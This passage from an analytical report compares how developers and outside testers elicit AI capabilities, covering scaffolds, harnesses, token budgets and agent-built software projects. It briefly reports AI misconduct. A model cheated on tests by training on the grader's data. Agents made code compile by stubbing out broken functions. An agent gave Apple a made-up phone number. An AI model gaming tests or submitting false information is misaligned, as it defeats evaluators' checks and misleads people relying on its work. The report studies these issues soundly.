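|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252-fold | Between 8 and 40 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190-fold | Just under 8 hours |
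| Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427-fold | Over 40 hours |
| Mythos Preview | Standard | 399-fold | Over 40 hours |

Mythos Preview's 399-fold result with the standard scaffold was about 7% below Opus 4.6's earlier 427-fold result with the experimental one. Judging by the publication dates, the experimental scaffold gave a lead of roughly two months or slightly more. The true figure could be quite different, because Anthropic doesn't say when it ran either test. Outsiders would also have needed access to Mythos Preview to catch up this way.

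Two months may be a low estimate for more typical periods. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's gains were above its earlier trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that models' time horizons doubled about 2.9 times between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. At the previous pace of one doubling every three months, that would have taken over eight months. The estimate assumes that time horizons keep rising in step with an index of general capabilities, which is hard to check with models this capable.

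The results in the table call for caution because the maximum evidently varies for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Opus 4.5 reached 252-fold with the standard scaffold, more than the newer Opus 4.6, although Anthropic considers Opus 4.6 better in almost all respects. The experimental scaffold's advantage is a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.2 if its result is compared with Opus 4.5's.

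The two highest results, 399-fold and 427-fold, could also be close together because the chip limits how fast any kernel can run. Anthropic doesn't say how near they are to that limit. If they are near it, the limit may have hidden an advantage for Mythos Preview on the task. Anthropic gives no result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold, so it is unknown whether the gap between scaffolds is smaller for the new model.

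Anthropic seems to have checked the Mythos Preview result more closely. It excluded runs that failed its validation and had people review every run with a maximum score. These checks were needed because the model had found two new ways to cheat on other tests in the group. In one case, it trained a forecasting model on the data the grader used for scoring.

Anthropic also found that its software had been limiting models with 1-million-token context windows to 200,000 tokens. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the best kernel speedup in the updated table was still 190-fold, so the limit doesn't seem to explain the low standard score. But Anthropic hadn't noticed the error when it released Opus 4.6, which shows that developers can accidentally under-elicit their own models.

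### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The nonprofit ARC Prize described its two scaffolds much more fully when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model that takes more actions to win gets less credit.

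ARC Prize calls its scaffolds harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. The table gives the score and cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
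|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action, and the Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning from one request to the next. It also shortens long histories through compaction, as Codex does. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Suppose Astra has worked out that one button turns a bridge and has planned its next six moves. On the next move, it still has the plan and the reasoning behind it with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness it has to work out again whatever it didn't write down.

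In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

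The effect of reasoning effort on Astra's scores depends on the harness. Across effort levels, the scores range over 45 points with the Standard harness but stay within about 3 points of each other with the Provider Adapter. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. A tester who used only the Standard harness would therefore have reached a very different conclusion about reasoning effort from one who used only the Provider Adapter.

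On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the higher-scoring Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The gap in scores would probably have been even wider if both harnesses had had the same limited token budget. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so a tester who kept to that limit could not have completed any of them.

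ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run, so small differences in the table mean little. Chance variation might explain why the Standard harness scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning effort. Another possibility is that a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into notes that the harness keeps. The main comparison holds either way, because the Provider Adapter leads by at least 35 points at every effort level.

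### Which score measures the model

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It argues that the harness provides all the information a player needs and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to remember. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the same harness, so Astra's 62.7% was already a very large improvement. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effects of a new model and a new harness.

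OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% as the model's score and says that Astra saturates the benchmark. OpenAI argued in July that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them this way in ChatGPT and Codex. Removing the reasoning therefore tests the model in a condition that users seldom meet. People who play the games also remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, which supports OpenAI's view, though ARC Prize could answer that people don't need a special interface to remember.

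The neutrality of the official harness was disputed. Even an interface that is identical for every model can suit some models better than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standardised approach as the fair one. One question was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features of the Claude interface.

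ARC Prize had a stronger reason to exclude scaffolds built for particular games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test ARC Prize ran with Duke University, in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill in the familiar game evidently came from the people who made the harness. This reason hardly applies to the Provider Adapter, because keeping the model's reasoning and shortening its history give no hints about any game.

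The Standard score is useful for comparing models, as are scores from standard scaffolds on coding benchmarks. For a capability threshold, the 99.9% score matters more, because anyone who can use Astra with these features can get that performance. If the threshold had been 80%, testers using only the Standard harness would have wrongly placed Astra below it at every level of reasoning effort.

Here an outside tester, ARC Prize, reproduced the developer's best result by running the Provider Adapter itself. TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features that any programmer can call. The earlier shortfall with GPT-5.6 Sol came from the choice of settings, and OpenAI had explained those settings publicly more than a month before Astra's launch. Results from Anthropic's experimental scaffold are harder to reproduce because outsiders have no description of it.

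Outsiders can also find improvements themselves. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared all the levels with a harness from Nvidia. TNW doesn't say how much of that harness was specific to the games, so it may be closer to the Duke case than to the Provider Adapter.

### From puzzles to code

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models play unfamiliar games, so the size of Astra's gap can't be carried over to software work. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems. The games also depend heavily on memory, because the screen doesn't show what a player has worked out about the rules. In a software project, much of the progress is saved in the files, so an agent that has forgotten its reasoning can reread the code, rerun the tests and see what it has already changed.

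The underlying problem can still affect coding agents. An agent that loses its reasoning after each command may retry a repair it already rejected or drop a plan that involved several files. This might waste a few minutes on a short bug fix and should waste more on longer jobs. OpenAI says the July case wasn't the first time it had traced low public benchmark scores to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. Testers can check for the fault fairly easily by looking at the contents of each request to the model.

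Astra did write code in another ARC Prize test, which used a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would go, then checked the predictions against the game. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its human tests could not run code.

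A near-perfect score on the puzzles does not make Astra the best coding model. TNW reports that Astra, running in Codex, scored 67 on a coding index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, level with Claude Opus 5 and three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 includes a more direct comparison on coding, using an OpenAI model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in Anthropic's tests with the general-purpose scaffold Terminus-2 and 64.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. The gap of about 7 points is much smaller than Astra's 37, and Anthropic, an outside tester here, could close it by using a public product.

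## The UK AI Security Institute's test of larger token budgets

The token budget is probably the easiest part of a developer's set-up for an outside tester to match, because anyone can buy more tokens, while a developer can keep its best scaffold or checkpoint in-house. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much stopping a model too early lowers its score. On two coding benchmarks, they found that extending already large budgets added very little, while letting the model submit more than one answer added over 10 points.

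### Six models and nearly 24,000 attempts

The team tested Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. For coding, it used 86 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes its tasks as changes to real software projects that may take a professional hours to days. The other three benchmarks were FrontierMath (12 advanced mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert-level questions) and HealthBench (100 medical conversations).

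Every model ran in the same ReAct-style loop. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on its answers and five without. An attempt could use up to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 5 to 10 million on the other benchmarks. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary the model wrote.

The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, whereas most benchmarks end an attempt at the first submission. After each submission, the model received a prompt to consider whether its approach was likely correct, then to refine the answer or try something substantially different. In runs with feedback, it was also told whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In runs without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. On the coding tasks, the attempt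 also ended if the model submitted three or more times in a row without running a command and a second model judged the answers equivalent.

The team added results from two earlier AISI cybersecurity tests, which used a similar method but some different models. One was a set of 71 short hacking challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens each. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of up to 100 million tokens.

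### How to read a success curve

For each attempt, the team recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The success curve shows the share of attempts that had succeeded within each budget up to the limit. The team can therefore use one set of long runs to estimate the score at any smaller budget, provided the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

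To check whether a curve was still rising at the limit, or cap, the team calculated

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2),

where *y* is the success rate at a given budget. Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. Suppose that out of 400 attempts, 232 have succeeded by 5 million tokens and 238 by the cap of 10 million. The success rate rises from 58% to 59.5%, so *g* is 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5 points per tenfold increase.

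McFadyen and colleagues treat growth below 1 point per tenfold increase in token budget as weak. A gain of about 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to pass that threshold. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 attempts with feedback and 500 without, so two successes during that doubling could make a curve count as still rising.

All six models tested on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten tested on the short hacking challenges. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving both with and without feedback, Opus 4.5 only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it. A few late successes could easily produce a pattern this irregular.

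### What the larger budgets added

The team compared scores at its own limits with scores at the budgets evaluators typically use. Public leaderboards for the two coding benchmarks limit time or turns instead of tokens, so the team counted how many tokens its runs had used when they reached those limits. Typical budgets ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and from 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The coding gains in the table are measured from the upper end of these ranges. The fourth column adjusts for the size of the budget increase, assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

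| Benchmark | Budget increase (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from repeated submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 14.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 17.3 |

The coding benchmarks gained much less than the 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but their token budgets also grew much less. Terminal-Bench gained 1.3 points from a 37% larger budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, that is more than the gain on Humanity's Last Exam and not far below the gain on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure is very uncertain (±11 points, from only 12 tasks). Terminal-Bench scores might not keep rising at that rate, but this result is little evidence that they have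 levelled off. Of the two coding benchmarks, only SWE-Bench Pro clearly gained little from extra tokens.

The reported gain is larger when the starting budget is smaller. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains in the table if most of the improvement comes before the upper end of the typical range. That upper end is generous, since on Terminal-Bench it corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes. A tester who stops SWE-Bench Pro runs after 50 turns, as Deng and Da did, allows only about half a million tokens and could miss far more than 0.3 points. METR's rerun with 32 million tokens barely changed its result, but it had also started from a fairly large budget.

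Outside testers often can't tell which budget they would have to match. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks they studied, including developers' system cards and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit and 46% didn't say how many submissions the model could make.

### Why repeated submission added more

The gains from repeated submission are measured over the whole run, but those from larger budgets only over its last part. If a model submits a wrong fix after 1 million tokens and a correct one after 3 million, the success counts towards the 14.4 points gained from repeated submission on SWE-Bench Pro, but not towards the 0.3 points gained beyond 16 million tokens. A test that ends at the first submission would miss this success at any budget, because the model couldn't use the remaining tokens.

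Most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro didn't depend on feedback. Repeated submission added 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it, and 90% of the gain came within three or four submissions. On Terminal-Bench, it added 8.4 points without feedback and 12.4 with it. Models needed up to 14 submissions without feedback, and 5 with it, to get 90% of that gain.

The results without feedback are still somewhat generous, because any correct submission earned credit even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, whereas in real use someone has to choose one answer. When the team scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it. The SWE-Bench Pro result must refer to the last submission, since counting only the first would remove the gain altogether. Asking the model to reconsider its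 work, without telling it whether it was right, therefore seems to have raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by about 13 points. Many of the failures this prevented would probably count as spurious under METR's guidelines, and any outside tester can add such a prompt.

### Why the SWE-Bench Pro curve is flat

On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of attempts ended with a correct answer, 31.0% ended because the model kept repeating itself, and 0.3% ran out of tokens, so a higher limit could hardly have changed the score. It is unclear whether a better scaffold could have raised the score by using the leftover tokens, for example by starting again whenever the model got stuck. The limit mattered more on Terminal-Bench, where 13.2% of attempts with feedback ran out of tokens.

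The models may also have been close to the highest score that SWE-Bench Pro allows. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, often because hidden tests require details that the instructions don't mention. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 27.4% of tasks broken, and its review by software engineers found 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

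If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the maximum success rate would be around 70%, which is roughly where the six models ended up. Even the oldest could solve the same 71 of the 100 tasks as the newest. However, models can still pass some broken tasks because the tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes, and OpenAI reports that the best models reached 80.3% on the full public set. Some scores may also be too high. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence about harder or cleaner coding tasks.

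### When feedback is realistic

Telling a model whether its answer is correct is realistic if the person using the model could also check the answer. For example, a programmer who translates a program into another language can run the old test suite on the new version. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where such checks already exist.

SWE-Bench Pro is less suitable because its hidden tests usually come from the finished change, so a programmer starting work on that change wouldn't have them yet. Suppose the task is to limit how often a program retries a failed download, and the hidden tests expect a setting called "max_retries". A model that calls it "retry_limit" fails the tests even if it has done the job properly. With feedback, it can try other names until one passes, which raises its score without making it better at programming.

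Feedback can also end an attempt too early. If the tests check too little, the run stops at the first version that passes, even if it is incomplete. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found such tests in 4.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and its engineers found them in 9.4%. But feedback can't explain most of the gain from repeated submission, since it added only about 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

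### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester can spend 30 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 3 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short attempts succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench. Splitting helped only when the total budget was at least about 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro or 5 million on Terminal-Bench, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models tended to gain less, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt on Terminal-Bench.

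A much smaller test had the opposite result. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested an older model, Sonnet 4, on 15 hard coding tasks. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80.0% of the tasks and a single loop with feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93.3% and separate attempts solved 77.8%. Separate attempts repeat the same early work, while a loop with enough tokens can correct its mistakes.

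On very long runs, starting again can work better than continuing. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems that are scored numerically rather than pass or fail. They compared each agent's progress with the gain expected from making independent fresh starts and keeping the best result. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single further attempt with odds of 10 to 1, which equals 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Fresh starts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

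The agents often improved faster than this at first, but more slowly by the end. On a problem about packing shapes, three medium-length sessions beat one session of 100 million tokens by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. They beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, also found little benefit from longer sessions. On a machine-learning task, doubling the time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, and small teams of agents that shared notes did better.

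These comparisons all keep the best attempt, which requires a reliable way to recognise it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) treats choosing by the benchmark's own tests as an upper bound. When other methods have to choose, the gains vary widely:

- *SWE-World* (2026) reports that a model trained to judge fixes raised a score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2% by choosing among eight attempts.
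- *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports a gain of only 4.5% for its largest model from 32 attempts, far short of what perfect selection would have achieved.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a gain of 2.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro when the model checked its own parallel attempts.

A verifier can also guide an agent as it works. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a trained model scores possible actions before the agent carries one out. McFadyen and colleagues did not try verifier-guided search or scaffolds built for particular benchmarks, and they call their results a conservative lower bound. A developer with a good verifier for its own model could get better results from the same number of tokens, and an outside tester would have to build or train a verifier to match them.

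### Newer models and longer tasks

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Using a regression, they estimated that a Terminal-Bench task of average difficulty was about 25 percentage points more likely to be within reach of the newest model than the oldest. On tasks within reach, the newest model's success rate was about 15 points higher, and it used about a third fewer output tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference in reach was only 3.5 points, which again suggests that the benchmark left little room for improvement.

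Extra tokens may help a model succeed if it can notice a mistake and recover, but they are useless to a model that is stuck. AISI says that newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

A fixed token budget can therefore understate how much newer models have improved. In AISI's hacking challenges, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks could be solved only with 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 each on average, so a small organisation could afford a modest number of them. AISI warned that METR's results suggest this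 pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

The token limits in McFadyen and colleagues' study would matter most on longer coding tasks. AISI compared human working times with the fewest tokens any model had needed, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking challenges. It estimates that a task that takes a person one minute requires thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The variation is large, but a limit of 10 million or 30 million tokens would probably end a week-long project long before it was finished.

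*AutoDataBench* (2026) describes work that needed more time. Agents had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. They could judge the difficulty only by running that model and adjusting their drafts. One agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184 with a 45-minute limit and 0.541 with a 180-minute limit, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 long software tasks, reports an average of 27.2 million tokens per run and a maximum of 877.4 million. Running every task five times costs tens of thousands of dollars.

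## Whole projects built by teams of agents

The longest SWE-Marathon run used 877 million tokens. Early in 2026, Anthropic used about two and a half times as many on a single program, and in May it used several times more on another. It is unclear whether outside testers can run agents at that scale.

### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens, wrote 140 million and produced about 100,000 lines of code, for just under $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It can also build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

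Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its task file. A loop a few lines long then started a fresh session. No agent was in charge, and the agents could communicate only through the shared files. Carlini gave some of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

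Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback, because agents with poor tests solve the wrong problem. He kept test output short to save space in the context window. He also added a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, since Claude can't track time and would otherwise spend hours testing. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could detect whether it had broken something, but different agents ran different samples, which together covered all the tests.

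This approach stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures to share out, but building the kernel is one large task, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with a new test script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the agent could switch more files to GCC until it found the ones responsible. This let each agent work on a different bug. Few software projects have a trusted reference like GCC, so this method won't always be available.

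The compiler still calls GCC for a piece of start-up code on x86 processors, because its own version is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. It lacks a reliable assembler and linker, the tools for the last steps of building a program. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs often broke working code, and he thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

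Anthropic published the code, so outsiders could examine it. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed it and was generally impressed. Other reactions were harsher, and the first entry in the project's public list of faults is titled "Hello world does not compile". Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, consider the project strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that the result meets professional standards.

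### Bun's move to a new language in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes porting Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in May 2026. He used about 50 Claude Code workflows and, for much of the work, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He wanted the change because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused leaks and crashes in Bun.

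Each workflow was a loop in which one agent wrote or repaired some code, at least two others looked for bugs, and another applied the corrections. The agents looking for bugs saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. Up to 64 agents worked at once. Sumner had prepared by discussing with Claude for about three hours how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and he tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the full translation took about two days. None of the new code worked at that point, and the agents still had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors.

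After that, Bun's existing test suite guided the work. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. On one Linux system, it runs about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. The tests still missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known cases, all since fixed, in which the port broke something that had worked before. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Bun's original language and Rust, but that Rust leaves out of release builds.

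Sumner was the only engineer on the port, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output and changing the loops when something went wrong. Two minutes into the first full run, for instance, agents were undoing each other's work with git commands, so he had Claude ban those commands. Later, agents made the code compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones, so he gave the reviewing agents a rule against such workarounds. He also knew the code unusually well because he had written the original version of Bun. He estimates that three engineers with the same knowledge would have needed about a year without AI, though no one has tested that estimate.

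Some outside evidence supports his account. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. He also found that the embedded version of Bun was 1.4.0, which Bun had so far released only in its preview channel. The port was therefore running in a widely used product by July, but Willison's check can't show how many faults it has.

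Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, doubts in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the test suite is good enough. He points out that the same tests had let many bugs through in the old version, so he sees no reason to trust them to check a million new lines of code that people had not reviewed. Sumner read a lot of the new code, though he could hardly have read all of it in 11 days. Kelley's objection is strongest for behaviour that the tests don't cover. For behaviour they do cover, the tests are good evidence that the new version behaves like the old one, which is most of what a port has to achieve.

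### What a repeat would take

An outside tester would first need the same model. Carlini published his account on 5 February, when Opus 4.6 was brand new, so he probably ran much of the project before outsiders could use it. The previous model, Opus 4.5, would not have been enough, because the compiler Carlini got with it passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Fable 5 has since become available to outsiders, but possibly not in the form Sumner used. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research and development. It is unclear whether the limits would affect a port like Bun's.

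Sumner estimates that the tokens would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Five repeats would cost over $800,000, compared with about $100,000 for five compilers, not counting staff. AI companies usually cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute, so a tester might also have to negotiate a higher limit. Over 11 days, Sumner's agents read 5.9 billion tokens of new text and wrote 690 million, an average of about 370,000 read and 44,000 written per minute. They also reread 72 billion tokens that Anthropic's servers had stored from earlier requests.

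Testers may have more trouble finding a new project than finding the money. The compiler and the new version of Bun are both public, so future models may be trained on them. For a clean test of a later model, a tester would need another codebase of several hundred thousand lines, with thorough tests that don't depend on the programming language, and preferably an engineer who knows it as well as Sumner knew Bun.

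The methods are fairly easy to copy. Carlini printed his loop in full, and Sumner used a feature of Claude Code for his workflows. Anthropic has also published a step-by-step guide. In it, the company says its individual developers used Opus 4.8 as well as Fable 5 to port ten code packages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. The method therefore seems to work for people other than Sumner, although all of them were Anthropic staff.

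### What outsiders have done at this scale

Companies that don't train the models they use have already run projects as large as the compiler. Kapoor and colleagues list several in a survey of such work. In January 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor used hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a web browser with over a million lines of code. The agents used about 3 billion tokens in a week, more than Carlini's agents used. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for real use. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to reproduce 94% of the interface of Next.js, a popular web framework, for about $1,100. Existing software and tests helped considerably.

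These companies wanted to build something or to promote their tools. Kapoor and colleagues argue that independent researchers should run such projects as tests, which they call open-world evaluations. Researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and read the records of the run instead of relying on a score. They may step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability they want to measure, as long as they report doing so.

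For their first trial, the testers asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They used Opus 4.6 with the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, and did two practice runs to find faults in the set-up. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, filled in Apple's forms and submitted it in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple took ten days to decide, and the agent spent about $975 checking for the decision. Apple approved the app, although its sound switch does nothing and the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number.

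The researchers intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The app was far smaller than the compiler, so the trial is better evidence about handling accounts and forms than about large-scale programming.

In a harder test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent ran Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw for six days, with $3,000 for tokens and extra money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, though most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

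| Project | Run by | Model | Time | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Anthropic researcher | Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| Bun port | Anthropic engineer | Mostly pre-release Fable 5 | 11 days | About $165,000 |
| Web browser | Cursor | GPT-5.2 | 1 week | $10,000–50,000 |
| Next.js copy | Cloudflare engineer | Claude | About 1 week | About $1,100 |
| iPhone app | Kapoor and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | 10 days, mostly waiting | About $1,000 |
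| Two research papers | Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | 6 days each | Under $1,500 each |

The research papers would probably have failed even with a larger budget, since neither agent used even half of its tokens. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

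The scaffold may have contributed to the agent's failures, because a bug in OpenClaw forced 19 restarts over the two runs, and the agent lost some of its context each time. As a check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways, though the team had put less work into adapting Codex. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and the team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

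The rejections don't show that developers can do better. Anthropic's staff might get better papers from a stronger model, but Anthropic's figures on its internal use of agents don't cover these two questions. The type of task is a more likely reason for the contrast with the compiler and Bun. Agents working on those two could test each change to see whether it helped, but no test can show an agent that its research idea is dull. None of these cases measures an elicitation gap, because a developer and an outside tester never attempted the same project.

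### One success or many attempts

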